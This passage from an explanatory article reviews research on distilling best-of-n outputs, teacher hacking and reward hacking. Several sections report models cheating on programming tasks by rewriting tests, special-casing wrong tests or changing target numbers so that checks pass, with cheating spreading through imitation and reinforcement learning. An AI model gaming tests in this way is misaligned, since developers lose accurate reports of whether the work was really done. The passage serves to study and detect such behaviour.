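Sessa and colleagues first tested the iterative method on summarisation. When they distilled a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the reward soon levelled off, earliest for best-of-4. The reward kept rising when they repeatedly distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4. At any given KL divergence, the fixed and repeated versions reached about the same reward.

The practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly distils best-of-2. For each prompt, the student writes one answer and a slowly updated copy of it, called the anchor, writes two. The student learns to imitate the better of the anchor's answers and receives a penalty of log 16 if its own answer scores below both. An answer of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2. This matches the ideal reward, log u, which is −log 2 at the median.

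The researchers trained Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared J-BOND with ordinary reinforcement learning at four strengths of KL penalty. J-BOND earned more reward at a given KL divergence than reinforcement learning did at any of the four strengths. Its KL divergence grew linearly, as the theory suggests, since each exact doubling of n adds nearly log 2 (0.69 nats).

These comparisons scored the policies with the same reward model used to train them. There was no gold reward, so the curves can't show whether or where true quality peaked. A better trade-off between proxy reward and KL is also weak evidence of better quality, because in OpenAI's 2022 experiment a KL penalty improved that trade-off but left the gold score unchanged.

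To check quality in other ways, Sessa and colleagues used Gemini, another Google model, to compare each policy's answers with those of three models from the company Mistral, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). They also ran four standard benchmarks.

| | Reinforcement learning | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
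| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

J-BOND did better in every row of the table, though Gemini's preferences were very close. But the researchers evaluated several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each method and reported the best ones, which hides any later decline. The results are evidence that J-BOND can produce a good policy at some point in training, but they don't show whether it can safely run for longer.

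### Imitating a teacher without search

Imitation can go wrong even if nobody selects the outputs. In ordinary distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher, whose outputs only approximate what the developer wants. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "teacher hacking" for cases where a student gets closer to its teacher but further from the true target.

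A student trained to match a teacher can end up further from the ideal policy than it started. Suppose the ideal policy would give answer A 50% of the time, the teacher gives it 70% of the time, and the student starts at 40%. As the student moves towards the teacher, it first approaches the ideal and then passes it. It ends up 20 percentage points away from the ideal, having started 10 points away.

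To measure this, the researchers used three models in much the same way as OpenAI had used gold and proxy reward models:

- The oracle, with 3 billion parameters, defined the true target. It wrote summaries for 25,000 prompts, on which the other two models trained first.
- The teacher, with 800 million parameters, then supplied outputs for 200,000 prompts.
- The student, with 250 million parameters, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (roughly, each next word or part of a word).

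The student was trained for 50 passes through the data, and its distance from the teacher and the oracle was measured on new prompts. When the teacher's outputs were fixed in advance, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, while its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Because the student was still getting better at imitating the teacher on new prompts, this isn't ordinary overfitting. When either the teacher or the student generated new outputs for every batch, the student's distance from the oracle kept falling.

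The same difference between fixed and fresh data appeared in translation and instruction-following, and with other measures of the mismatch. One exception was a 77-million-parameter student trained on fixed data by the 800-million-parameter teacher. It eventually moved away from the teacher too, which suggests ordinary overfitting.

Diversity seemed to be the main reason fresh data helped. The researchers used a half or a fifth as many prompts, with two or five outputs for each, so the total number of fixed outputs stayed the same. The student imitated the teacher almost as well as before, but ended up further from the oracle. Reducing the variety of prompts had almost no effect in translation, where the sentences were already short and fairly similar. Adding a second and third output for every prompt brought the student closer to the oracle on all three tasks.

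Developers need to replace only some of the fixed data. When the student wrote 10% of the training outputs afresh, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem disappeared. Training for only one to three passes over the data also avoided it.

The explanation for this result is less certain than the result itself. In the simple example above, the student would move past the ideal with either fresh or fixed outputs, because both have the teacher's 70% on average. The teacher's errors therefore can't fully explain the difference between fixed and fresh data. Repeated training on the same texts probably also teaches the student accidental features of those texts. The experiment used small models and measured distance from another model, not quality as judged by people.

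Fresh data also doesn't prevent over-optimisation in best-of-n distillation, because each new winner reflects the same reward model's errors. J-BOND already uses fresh outputs at every step. However, winners tend to be more alike than plain samples, so a developer who reuses a fixed set of them for many passes might have both problems, though Tiapkin and colleagues didn't test selected outputs.

How closely a student matches its teacher can be a poor measure of success in newer systems too. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the best student had a final success rate of 53.9% on its training tasks but agreed with its teacher only 57.3% of the time. The comparison students had lower success rates but agreed with the teacher between 62.5% and 78.1% of the time. The comparison wasn't equal, though, because the best student had used about three times as much of the teacher's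 output.

### Cheating that passes the filter

Many developers select outputs with an automatic test instead of a reward model. They let a model attempt each problem, discard the attempts that fail, and train on the rest. Any attempt that passes the test without solving the problem stays in the training data.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file for its solution and another containing the test. It could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that everything passed. The researchers could always check whether the model had really solved the puzzle, so they knew the true reward exactly.

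OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 attempts, of which 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of those involved cheating. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate all the passing attempts, then used reinforcement learning with the test result as the main reward.

The models hardly ever cheated after imitation alone, but some cheated much more often after reinforcement learning was added. Qwen2.5-7B hadn't learned to cheat when it went straight into reinforcement learning. When it was trained by imitation first, it ended up cheating on 96% of problems, and its true reward collapsed. Cheating learned on the puzzle also carried over to other programming problems, including the HumanEval benchmark.

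Models varied a lot in how readily they learned to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated even after imitating the contaminated data, and two smaller models had cheating rates below 20%. But of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat without any examples.

With the dataset fixed at 2,000 examples, three small models generally began cheating earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples showed cheating than when 5% did. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, eventually cheated about 80% of the time whatever the percentage.

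This makes a single round of best-of-n distillation look less safe than the earlier table suggests. Raising the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 0.4% does little harm by itself. But if the developer then runs reinforcement learning against the same proxy, the policy starts out producing more of the behaviour that the proxy overrates. The imitated examples may also determine how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target number. Because these were different models, imitation may not be the only cause of the difference.

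### Cheating learned from honest answers

Removing every cheating answer isn't always enough. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as cheating. The researchers prepared the training data in three steps:

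1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept one that another model judged honest. They then removed any remaining cheats and inspected the data by hand, which left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction to cheat.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had imitated was honest. Cheating fell when the researchers kept the instruction during training. Removing the instruction raised cheating nearly as much as ordinary training on only cheating answers.

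The researchers' main explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning written before each answer. Half of the examples contained a mention of the tests, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% contained a remark that a test was wrong. In some, the model considered a special case but then wrote a correct program. The filter checked only the program, but training also reinforced the reasoning.

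A second explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model's outputs pass on a trait to another copy of the same model without visible signs of it. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. But in every case, the model trained without the instruction cheated more than the one trained with it. Subliminal learning should mostly disappear between different models, so it can't be the whole explanation, though it may have strengthened the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

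One of several objections readers raised in the comments was that the result is less surprising than it looks, because developers already train models on prompted outputs so that the models behave as if the prompt were still there. On this view, the instruction to cheat influences everything the model writes, including its honest answers.

Another reader objected to the comparison with training on cheating answers. That training kept the instruction to cheat, so the model may have learned to follow the instruction rather than to cheat in general. A fairer comparison would have removed the instruction there too.

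A third objection was that the filter might discard the problems where cheating is most natural and keep those where the model talks about cheating but can't easily do it. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because even if the model cheated in 90% of its answers to a problem, there would be a 65% chance of at least one honest answer among the ten.

Others doubted whether the data was free of cheating. The researchers replied that they had found and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. They agreed that the most useful test still to be run was training on the programs without the reasoning. Until someone runs it, the role of the reasoning is plausible but unproven.

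*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a similar problem in reinforcement learning. A perfect monitor removed every cheating output from training, yet the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. An output counted as cheating only if the model overwrote the tests and also failed to write a fully correct solution. If the model overwrote the tests but solved the problem anyway, the output stayed in, and training reinforced the overwriting. The researchers therefore also used a stricter monitor, which raised many false alarms, to catch attempts to cheat as well as successes.

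### Search winners compared with other outputs

A direct test would train one copy of a policy on outputs selected by search and another on an equal number of unselected samples from the original policy, then measure the true reward of both. None of these experiments does exactly this.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. In the paper's theoretical model, one answer in each pair is the best of K samples and the other is a plain sample. Each answer is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is δ standard deviations from the target. If K is large, the best sample lands almost on the target, and the pairs are (δ² + 1)/2 times as informative as pairs of plain samples, as measured by the curvature of the loss. They are five times as informative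 at δ = 3, but only half as informative at δ = 0, because the best sample is then always close to the policy's mean.

Search therefore helps most when the policy is far from the target. This conclusion depends on the theory's assumption that the search selects by true reward, not by a learned score.

Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on three versions of a dataset. The first used the original preferred answers. The second replaced them with the highest-scoring of several answers from the starting policy, and the third used the highest-scoring answers from the policy trained on the second. The second policy beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, the third beat the second in 52.1%, and the third beat the first in 58.6%. They saw no sign of exploitation in the answers. But a reward model both selected the training answers and scored the policies, so the gains may partly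 reflect its errors. The baseline was also trained on answers from the original dataset rather than unselected samples from the policy.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) compared two ways of finding outputs for a model to imitate on tasks where it could cheat. In standard expert iteration, the model tries each task and then learns from its highly rewarded attempts. In the alternative, it also reflects on each attempt and tries again before the researchers select what it will imitate. Both methods select outputs by reward, but reflecting and retrying makes the search for reward stronger. The researchers concluded that the alternative may make GPT-4o-mini more likely to learn to cheat. In very rare cases, the model went on to the most serious forms of cheating in their tests.

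*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of selecting outputs could help. It studied reasoning tasks where a model could reach the right answer without solving the problem. In one, the prompt contained the answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as an identification number. Another used multiple-choice questions, so guesses were sometimes right. Selecting outputs by their final answers therefore kept faulty reasoning along with sound reasoning.

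Reinforcement learning on these tasks sharply raised accuracy on the training problems, while accuracy on test problems stagnated or fluctuated. The model was learning to exploit the loopholes instead of solving the problems.

The researchers then tried to select outputs whose reasoning was sound, using information that the answer check lacked. For each output, they calculated how training on it would change parts of the model, and compressed the result into a short list of numbers. They sorted these lists into two clusters, and a strong language model read 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contained the faulty reasoning. Training the model to imitate outputs chosen by their closeness to the sound cluster reduced the exploitation of loopholes and improved performance on the true task. It also narrowed the gap between models trained with the loopholes and models trained without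 them.
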